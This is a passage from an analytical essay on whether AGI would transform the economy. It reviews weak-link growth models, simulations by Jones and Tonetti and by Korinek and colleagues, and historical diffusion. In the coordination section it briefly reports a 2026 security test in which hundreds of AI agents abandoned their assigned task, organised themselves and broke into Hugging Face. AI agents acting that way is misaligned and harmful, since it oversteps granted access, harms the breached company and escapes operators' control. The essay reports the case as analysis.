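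The same arithmetic explains why growth isn't explosive today. When only capital can accumulate, β is nearer 0.3, the sum is about 0.62, and the feedback weakens over time unless the population grows. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this fits history. For most of the past, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. In the 20th century, richer families had fewer children, which broke the link between output and the number of workers, and growth stopped accelerating. They concede that the data for the distant past are disputed, and that institutions may explain growth better than population does. This evidence makes the model a credible account of the past, but nobody has observed an economy in which output can be used to buy more workers.

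Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined both loops in their 2019 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another in both research and the production of goods. They found that explosive growth is possible if AI takes over every task in both. In some versions of the model, output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so growth would presumably speed up until it met a limit the equations leave out, such as energy or land.

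Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine such objections and conclude that none is decisive. For example, they think regulation could hold growth down, but only if governments cooperate for a long time, because the rewards for building AI are large and training it keeps getting cheaper. They say people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against high confidence in that figure.

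The case for explosive growth is probably strong if AI can replace workers in every task, but it depends heavily on that condition. Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed that if some tasks still need workers, growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

### Weak links

Economists describe how well one task can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, an economy can make up for a shortage of one thing with plenty of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks hold back the total. A common formula for output Y from n tasks is:

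Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and people produce 10 units of each. Then 1/Y is the sum of ten terms of 1/10, so output is 1. If machines can do five of the tasks without limit, those five terms fall to zero, the other five still add up to 1/2, and output is 2. If the workers from the automated tasks then spread evenly across the other five, each of those has twice as many workers and produces 20 units. The five terms then add up to 1/4, and output is 4.

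If machines can produce unlimited output in a share s of the tasks, total output rises to 1/(1−s) times its old level when workers stay in their old tasks, and to 1/(1−s)² times when workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones.

| Share of tasks with unlimited machine output | Output if workers stay put (old level = 1) | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
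| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The top row is roughly the case of software. Jones and Tonetti (2026), two Stanford economists, point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that software is only about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if nothing else changed. When tasks differ in importance, the gain from automating some of them depends on their share of spending, not on how many there are.

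Even a large improvement in one field can therefore have a modest effect. In 2023, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, gave the example of an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes the writing a hundred times faster, the economy may only double, because people still need buildings and those take as long to construct as before. They made the same point about research. If a discovery requires both summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, a machine that reads every paper instantly doesn't speed up the pipetting. They concluded that AI might be "transformative" in the way the internet was, which is far below Karnofsky's bar. Their list of what AI could not yet do is three years old, but their point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

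The bottleneck argument implies a limit on the gain, though not necessarily a small one. By Muehlhauser's figures, world output per person rose roughly 33-fold or more between 1800 and 2000. In the example, machines would match this rise by taking over about 83% of tasks if workers moved to the rest, or 97% if they did not. An AI that did 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold while people still did the other tenth. That gain would count as transformative judged by income alone.

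The hundredfold figure is generous, partly because it assumes that machines can produce without limit. If they raised output only a hundredfold in 90% of tasks, total output would rise about 9-fold if workers stayed put and 53-fold if they moved. The figure also assumes that workers would be good at the remaining tasks, but not every accountant can become an electrician. The elasticity might also be lower than 0.5. In general, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ) if workers stay and 1/(1−σ) if they move. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating 90% of tasks raises output about 2.7-fold or 27-fold. A bounded gain can still be transformative, but only if machines do the great majority of tasks and people can change jobs.

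The faster growth would also be temporary. Once machines had taken over every task they could, growth would fall back to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks. A hundredfold rise over 50 years would mean growth of nearly 10% a year, while the same rise over 200 years would mean little more than 2%, roughly the usual rate in rich countries. Explosive growth could continue indefinitely only if machines took over every essential task, but AI could be transformative without doing so.

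According to the formula, hundreds of narrow systems that together automated 90% of tasks would raise output as much as an AGI that automated the same 90%. This counts against the claim that only AGI could be transformative, though a general system is the more obvious way to reach such a high share.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, and that this requirement delays the large gains. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This example fits computers, and perhaps many current AI systems, but it fits AGI poorly because choosing a hypothesis is an intellectual task that AGI could do by definition. AGI would remove many of today's weak links, so the important question is which ones would remain.

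Optimists also object that economists treat the weak links as more fixed than they are. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. Coey adds that the model has no digital workers that can multiply through investment, and no way for AI to speed up progress in AI specifically.

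The point about incentives is reasonable, but high prices have not always led to improvement. Ramani and Wang note that health care, education and construction have stayed hard to improve for decades while taking a growing share of spending. AGI might succeed where human researchers failed, particularly if the obstacle is a shortage of ideas, but it would help less if people want a human teacher or regulations limit building. Coey himself says that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building models with them.

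### What happens to growth and wages after AGI

Restrepo defines AGI more broadly than usual. In his model, AGI means that for every kind of work, including physical work, some finite amount of computation can replace a person. That amount may be very large, and using it may not be worthwhile. He also assumes that the world's computing power grows without limit.

He then divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

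From these assumptions he proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside some people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would become severe enough for someone to use computation to do the task. The weak links described in the previous section therefore disappear. People can keep a task to themselves forever without limiting growth if they can do without more of it.

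If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the world's computing power, H is the amount of computation it would take to replace all human workers, and A converts computation into output. Before AGI, production requires both people and computers, so a shortage of either limits output. After AGI, human work adds to the total amount of computation. As Q grows, H becomes a negligible share of that total, and output grows as fast as computing power.

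Restrepo reports that the world's computing power rose from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, which is about 29% a year. If output grew at that rate, growth would be close to the 30% a year usually taken as explosive. If AI also does scientific research, technology improves as computing power grows, so output grows faster than computing power. If the return to research is again 0.32, output would grow by close to 40% a year.

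Restrepo emphasises that even automated science does not lead to "a singularity or an infinite growth explosion". Erdil and Besiroglu reach a different conclusion mainly because they let the economy spend its growing output on more AI workers, while Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given from outside the model. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption seems more realistic once AI can build chip factories, although the supply of energy and materials might keep computing power on a steadier path. The disagreement matters little for whether AGI would be transformative, since growth of 29% for a few decades would be more than enough.

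Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up, and it could take a long time to get there. He puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second, using a 2023 estimate, and the brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would then match between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains. If AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much computation as a brain, it would add very little to a workforce of billions. At 29% growth a year, computing power would need more than 40 years to match the brains of everyone alive, even with the lower figure for the brain. AGI could be much more efficient than a brain, but the calculation shows how it might have small effects for decades even without a weak link.

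In Restrepo's model, once AI can do a worker's job, the worker earns what the computation needed to replace them could otherwise produce. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work would take computation that could produce $40 of output, the plumber earns $40 an hour, even when the economy is ten times larger. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. If automated science keeps improving technology, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise with it but fall ever further behind output.

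Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, so competitive wages outside the zone can't be lower on average. He admits that this fails if people in the zone would have to compete with AI for scarce land or energy. The argument also applies only to workers as a group, and particular workers could lose a great deal.

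Making human work unnecessary would transform the economy in a different way from raising incomes. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but after AGI nobody's work would be missed like that. Even if growth were slower than he expects, an economy that did not need most people's work would differ greatly from any since the agricultural revolution.

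### What the last weak link might be

Restrepo's conclusion that no essential task stays with people follows from his definition of AGI as able to do all of them. The usual definition covers only intellectual tasks. Economists and AI researchers have suggested several things that could still limit output once AGI in this narrower sense exists. The most fully worked out are physical work, human checking and coordination among AI agents.

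Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often harder for machines than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions and supposes that physical tasks take far more computation than cognitive ones, and that for some essential physical tasks no amount of computation is enough. In this model, people keep doing those tasks, and their share of income settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero.

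He illustrates this with an economy of two equally important tasks, one cognitive and one physical. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The dates mean little, since the example has only about half a million full-time workers and the computation requirements are rough guesses, but the example shows how long a gap between cognitive and physical automation could last.

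In Bara's model, output grows rapidly even during the 80 years in which people still do all the physical work. It grows about half as fast as computing power, or roughly 10% a year, because the model sets the elasticity between cognitive and physical work at 1, so more of one can always partly make up for less of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, doing half of all tasks by machine could raise output no more than fourfold. Physical work therefore slows a transformation in one model and could prevent it in the other, depending entirely on how well cognitive work can substitute for it.

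AGI as usually defined would not remove this weak link directly. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and an AI without a body can do neither. AGI could help design robots and their control software, because that is intellectual work. Bara's assumption that some physical tasks need infinite computation is hard to accept over the long run, because human brains control human bodies using finite computation. Building enough robots would still take factories, materials and years. If physical work were half of the economy and AGI made no progress on it, the gain would fall well short of the industrial revolution's. Whether AGI is transformative may therefore depend largely on whether it leads to good, cheap robots.

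Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once AI agents can do most measurable work cheaply, the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify it. The cost of doing a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. They expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen, partly because automating junior jobs removes the training that makes people expert enough to check the work.

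In a weak-link model, the steps that still need people limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose a piece of work used to take a person an hour, and a person now needs six minutes to check each piece the AI produces. However fast the AI is, each person can approve only ten pieces an hour, so output rises at most tenfold. If checking takes half an hour, output can at most double.

AGI as usually defined could do the checking, since auditing accounts or reviewing a proof is an intellectual task. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because systems with similar training make similar mistakes. This is a fair worry about copies of one model, but it is weaker for AI systems that differ from one another, or for methods such as computer-checked proofs that don't rely on the checker's judgment. People also don't verify most of their colleagues' work. They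 check samples, rely on reputation and sue when things go wrong, and they could extend much of this to AI.

AGI can't supply a person who takes responsibility, if laws or customers insist on one. But that requirement is a choice, and Catalini and colleagues expect that firms will often find it profitable to release work that nobody has checked. They think this would lead to a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and little real benefit. On their account, a shortage of human checking limits the good AI does more than the change it causes. Unchecked AI that reshaped the world might still meet Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI.

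*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes between AI agents' competence, which is how good they are at tasks such as coding or writing, and their coordination, which is how well they work with others. In the paper's model, better competence raises a firm's output at any given size, while better coordination raises the size at which a firm is most productive.

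They give coordination a score, and in their worked example the best firm size is 1.75/(1 − score) − 1. Workers who score 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is 16.5. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive, and one giant firm can outproduce many small ones. In the example, people always score below 1 because their attention is limited and information gets lost as it passes between them.

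In the model, a good team of people can also outperform an AI that beats the average person working alone. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing produces little alone, because the weak skill holds back the strong one. Imas and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 here as well, which gives the coder a combined score of 1.8. A writer with the opposite skills also scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each scores 5.

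They call an AI "minimal AGI" if it at least matches the average person in competence and coordination but is not better than the best person at every task and has a coordination score below 1. In their example, such an AI works best in firms of about seven copies. It lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one copy costs 1, but everyone keeps their job. The sudden shift to giant AI firms comes only when the coordination score passes 1. They suggest that poor coordination helps explain why AI's rapid improvement has had so little effect on the economy so far.

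Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents coordinate badly. In one set of tests, groups of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of misunderstandings between agents, lost context and poor checking. In another, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Both studies date from 2025, so newer systems may do better. They also mention an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in a security test built their own message board and some 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a coordination failure because the agents weren't doing their assigned task, but it could equally be evidence that large groups of agents can organise themselves when they share an aim.

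AGI may also coordinate better than people. Copies of one model can pass each other their complete working notes, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management.

AGI as usually defined would coordinate at least as well as people do, because managing a team is an intellectual task. It would therefore remove the need for human coordinators, but it might still face the limits that keep human firms from growing forever. Those limits don't seem to prevent an economy from growing, since human economies already consist of many firms of limited size and grow when the number of firms grows. If a seven-copy AI firm is worth running, an economy can run a million of them, as long as it has the computing power and customers for what they make. Imas and colleagues don't model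 an economy that reinvests its output in more copies, which is the step that produces explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. Poor coordination would make each copy less productive, and so its work more expensive, but it would not limit the number of copies.

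## What simulations fitted to economic data show

The weak-link formula can give almost any result, depending on how many tasks machines do, how quickly they take over the rest and how well one task can substitute for another. Several economists have estimated these numbers from data and used them to simulate future growth. Their results range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to infinite income by about 2060. Much of the difference comes from how much work they assume AI will do. Few of the simulations include AI that would count as AGI, so the low growth in many of them is weak evidence against the implication claim.

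### How much growth has come from automation

Jones and Tonetti begin with the past, because they treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. They split the growth of total factor productivity (output growth not explained by using more labour or capital) into two parts:

productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

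General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that helps everywhere. The second part is the extra gain from using machines, which improve faster than people.

In official statistics, productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Nobody collects statistics on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. They had it list, for each industry, 100 or more tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that a person could in principle do. They then had it estimate, for each decade, which tasks machines did and, where they did only part of one, what percentage. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000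 and 81% in 2023.

On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This leaves the same workers with fewer tasks, so each task gets more labour. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect alone would make labour more productive by 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. The statistics imply a rise of 2.3%, which leaves nothing for general improvement. Better machines must therefore account for nearly all of the 1.2%, which means they improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti treat this figure as a minimum because they assume that the tasks machines took over needed at least as much labour as the average task that people kept.

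They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task. At least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. Further improvements to those machines would then have added very little. Similarly, computers are vastly more powerful than in 2000, but their share of American income has fallen since then from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

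The 87% depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the elasticity and ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. With an elasticity of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the result would largely disappear. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. A language model's estimate of what fraction of a task machines did in 1957 is hard to check, and they have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to learn how consistent the answers are. It seems safer to conclude that automation mattered a great deal than to rely on the exact share.

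### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run this loop with two speeds of machine improvement.

In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti run three versions of this simulation. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in the long run. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth sinks towards 0.5% a year. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever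 reaching it, growth climbs slowly towards 19% a year. For the next 75 years, however, the three paths are indistinguishable. If this simulation is right, we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth figures whether machines will one day be able to do everything.

In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The starting point is unrealistic, since growth begins at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them.

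A rule of thumb from the paper explains why the two futures differ so much:

strength of the feedback ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth eventually explodes if the strength of the feedback is above 1. With human improvement of 0.5% a year and output growth of 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a strength of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. A lower elasticity, σ, weakens the feedback by making each remaining human task a tighter constraint. Even at a strength of 2, growth takes nearly 40 years to explode, because people must do the last weak-link tasks until machines can.

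Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and several already have. In the January draft, the feedback in the simulation based on past patterns was strong enough for an eventual explosion, and output in 2060 was 19% above the path without acceleration. By March, the more exact value for the feedback was 0.95, just too weak for an explosion, and the gain in 2060 was 13%. Jones presented newer figures in May, in which the gain in 2060 was about 15% and growth in the computer-like economy reached 13% by 2040, up from just under 10%. Every version shows a slow start, but the long-run outcome is so close to the threshold for an explosion that small changes in the estimates can reverse it.

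### Objections to projecting the past

Coey thinks the method is a reasonable way to measure past automation but says there is "nothing particularly 'AI'" about the model. Besides the missing digital workers, he doubts that research spending would keep producing ideas at the historical rate. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would raise the return on each dollar of research. He also objects that the model assigns every task to either a person or a machine. A person using AI might do a bottleneck task faster, which would ease the bottleneck before a machine could do the task alone. Each of these changes would probably speed up growth, but Coey does not estimate by how much.

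*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Its main claim is that robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. It argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

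That last point is overstated, because the formula applies to any scarce input, including energy, which the post accepts as a likely limit after 2030. But investment can increase the supply of energy, unlike the number of people. The forecast about robots is the weakest part of the argument. It takes a trend METR measured in the length of tasks AI can complete and extends it to physical work, based mainly on the improving dexterity of a few research robots.

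The blogger also says that with these dates, Jones's model should produce roughly the same growth forecast as the blogger's own. If so, the blogger and Jones disagree about when machines will be able to do general labour but largely agree about what would follow, which is all the implication claim concerns.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose values for how much AI will do by 2030 and calculate what each choice would mean for the United States. They call the results scenarios, not predictions, and give them no probabilities. Charles Jones worked on both this paper and the one with Tonetti, so the two models are not fully independent.

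The model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers, and all others, such as builders and electricians. AI affects only the cognitive group. When AI takes over a task, the displaced workers must look for jobs in the other group, which takes time and raises unemployment. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, higher than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

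All three scenarios start from estimates for mid-2026 and diverge afterwards. At the start, AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, judging by how people in each occupation use Anthropic's model, Claude. Based on government surveys of firms, Korinek and colleagues assume that people used AI for about a tenth of the work within those tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
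| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
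| Economic growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The next table uses the public equations to show which assumption matters most. It starts with the extreme scenario and replaces one assumption at a time with its modest value. It leaves out unemployment and new ideas, so the first figure is higher than the 32% that Korinek and colleagues report.

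| Assumptions | Output compared with an economy without AI |
|---|---|
| All extreme | +43% |
| Modest productivity gain | +31% |
| Modest replacement of workers and more new human tasks | +24% |
| Modest share of tasks that AI can affect | +14% |
| Modest use of AI within those tasks | +12% |
| Modest on both of the last two | +4% |

Most of the spread therefore comes from how much work people actually do with AI. An AI that more than doubles productivity adds only 4% to output if it does 4% of the work. Anton Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI able to do "amazing things" would have no economic impact if nobody used it. In these scenarios, the future rate of use is an assumption, and current data determine only its starting value.

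The results also depend on an assumption about capital. Automating office work takes computers, and in the extreme scenario the economy has 56% more capital by 2030 than it would have had without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that historical saving rates would not supply that much extra capital in five years. They argue that investors around the world would pay for the computers and that companies can build them within a year or two. If money or chips were scarcer, output would rise less.

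In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations would be a third higher. Total labour income would hardly change, so almost all of the extra output would go to the owners of capital, and labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 45%. Whether this would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense depends on how long the growth lasted. At 15.4% a year, output per person would take about 23 years to rise 33-fold, roughly the world's increase between 1800 and 2000. Korinek and colleagues end their simulations in 2030, largely because their model has no robots, an assumption they do not expect to stay realistic for much longer.

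Epoch AI gets even faster growth from a similar amount of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50% to 70%. These percentages count only tasks that AI takes over from now on, so they don't conflict with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines already do 81% of tasks while the economy grows at 2%. Jones and Tonetti count everything that machines have taken over, both before and since 1950. In both models, growth is fast when machines take over many tasks in a short time.

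### Low estimates, and a bet

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who suggested in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1% in total. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

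Acemoglu's method, which Korinek and colleagues also use as a starting point, multiplies the share of the economy's work that people do with AI by the cost saving on each piece of work. In the modest scenario, for example, AI does 4% of the work and cuts its cost by about a quarter, which raises productivity by about 0.7%. An estimate of this size is reasonable if AI will do only a small part of the work. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists much higher forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 points to growth each year, and McKinsey expected it to add 0.1 to 0.6.

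*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a LessWrong post, criticises Acemoglu for leaving out AI's effect on research. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields relying on heavy computing, could double productivity growth. The omission is serious over the long run but probably matters less over ten years. Korinek and colleagues include research, and in their extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, because ideas build up slowly and research still needs physical work. They describe their estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound, because it leaves out the possibility that research done by AI improves AI itself, except to the extent that they assume larger productivity gains from the start.

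Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that growth above 10% in advanced economies is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They are not sceptical about the technology. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers. They doubt that the real economy will satisfy all the conditions that such models take for granted:

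- AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, and not shift their spending to personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do no great economic damage.
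- AI would have to automate research and so speed up technology explosively.

Some of these conditions are more necessary than others. Erdil and Besiroglu's first loop gives 30% growth without any new technology, as long as AI workers are cheap enough to build, so explosive research may not be essential. The spending condition is harder to avoid because it is the weak-link argument applied to what people buy. If people spend most of their money on things that machines can't make, cheap machine output can't raise total output by much. AGI would meet some of the conditions more easily than today's AI does, but being able to do a task doesn't guarantee that firms will adopt AGI quickly or that customers will want what it produces.

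Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just high enough for them to lose. They do not claim to know what the economy will look like in 2080 or 2100, so their argument is about timing and barely affects the claim that AGI would necessarily be transformative. An AGI built in 2030 could still be transformative even if its effects took until 2070 to appear.

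Their baseline would also be a large change if it lasted. They point out that growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. Compared with 2% growth, it would make people nearly four times as rich after 50 years and nearly 14 times as rich after a century. That begins to approach the scale of the industrial revolution, though the comparison is generous because weak links could end the faster growth much sooner.

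### Whether any of the models include AGI

AGI as usually defined can do all the cognitive work that people do. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does about half of cognitive work by 2030, and in the modest scenario about 6%. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's reply also concern partial automation. The findings of these studies could be accurate for the AI they cover and still provide little evidence about the effects of AGI.

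In Jones and Tonetti's main simulations, machines take over more and more tasks gradually, at a pace based on the past, so AI never suddenly becomes able to do all intellectual work. Growth explodes in the versions where machines eventually do every task, but those machines can also do physical work, which AGI doesn't require. These versions therefore support the claim that AGI would necessarily be transformative if it came with capable robots.

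Jones and Tonetti come nearest to AGI in the usual sense in a side calculation, where they suppose that machines can produce unlimited amounts of everything a remote worker with a computer could do. They put pay for such work at a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18%. It rises by 50% at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. These figures assume that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all moved into physical work, and firms doubled the equipment there to match, output would be twice as high in each case, or about 2.4 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.3.

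Extending Korinek and colleagues' equations to AGI gives a similar figure. If AI did all cognitive work, with the same gain per task as in the extreme scenario, output would be about 2.4 times as high as without AI once everyone it displaced had found other work. Even if the gain per task were unlimited, output would rise less than sixfold. Korinek and colleagues designed their model for the years to 2030, so this extends it well beyond what they would claim for it. But two models with different elasticities and different data suggest that AGI would raise income far less than 33-fold if all it could do was today's intellectual work more cheaply.

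Neither calculation allows for AGI designing robots or speeding up research, either of which could lift the limit that physical work sets in these models. Economists have fitted the rest of the models' equations to decades of data on wages, capital and productivity, but no comparable data exist on how much AGI would speed up research or how soon it would lead to good, cheap robots.

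## What earlier technologies suggest

Nobody has data on how AGI would affect research or robotics, but economists can measure how long earlier technologies took to change the economy and how much they changed it. This record gives good reason to expect AGI's effects to be slow and weaker reason to expect them to be small. Slow effects alone would not disprove the claim that AGI would necessarily be transformative.

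### Why inventions take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the historical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide a technology's path into stages. Invention creates new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. During adoption and diffusion, people start using the products, and firms and public bodies change how they work to get the most from them. Invention can be sudden, but they argue that the later stages have their own limits on how fast they can happen.

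They compare two kinds of AI to show why the product stage can take so long. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets companies collect more realistic data, which improves the driving. But that loop took over two decades, because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of practice. Firms also rely on much unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each firm.

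At the later stages, people need time to change their habits, even when a product is free and available to everyone at once. Other changes require new laws or agreement between many organisations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Better technology has long existed, so further improvements to it would not necessarily solve the problem.

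Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same of AGI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world and that "even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain".

Even people who sell AI accept much of the first conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI development stopped at its current level, "the economic impact could be much greater than it is", according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). He blamed slow adoption by companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" given what is possible, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. The second conclusion is much more disputed and needs different evidence.

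### How factories switched to electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of American factories, which Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes in detail. In a typical 19th-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

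Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most early motors just replaced the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, electric motors stood in the basement next to the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but it drove the looms the same way as before.

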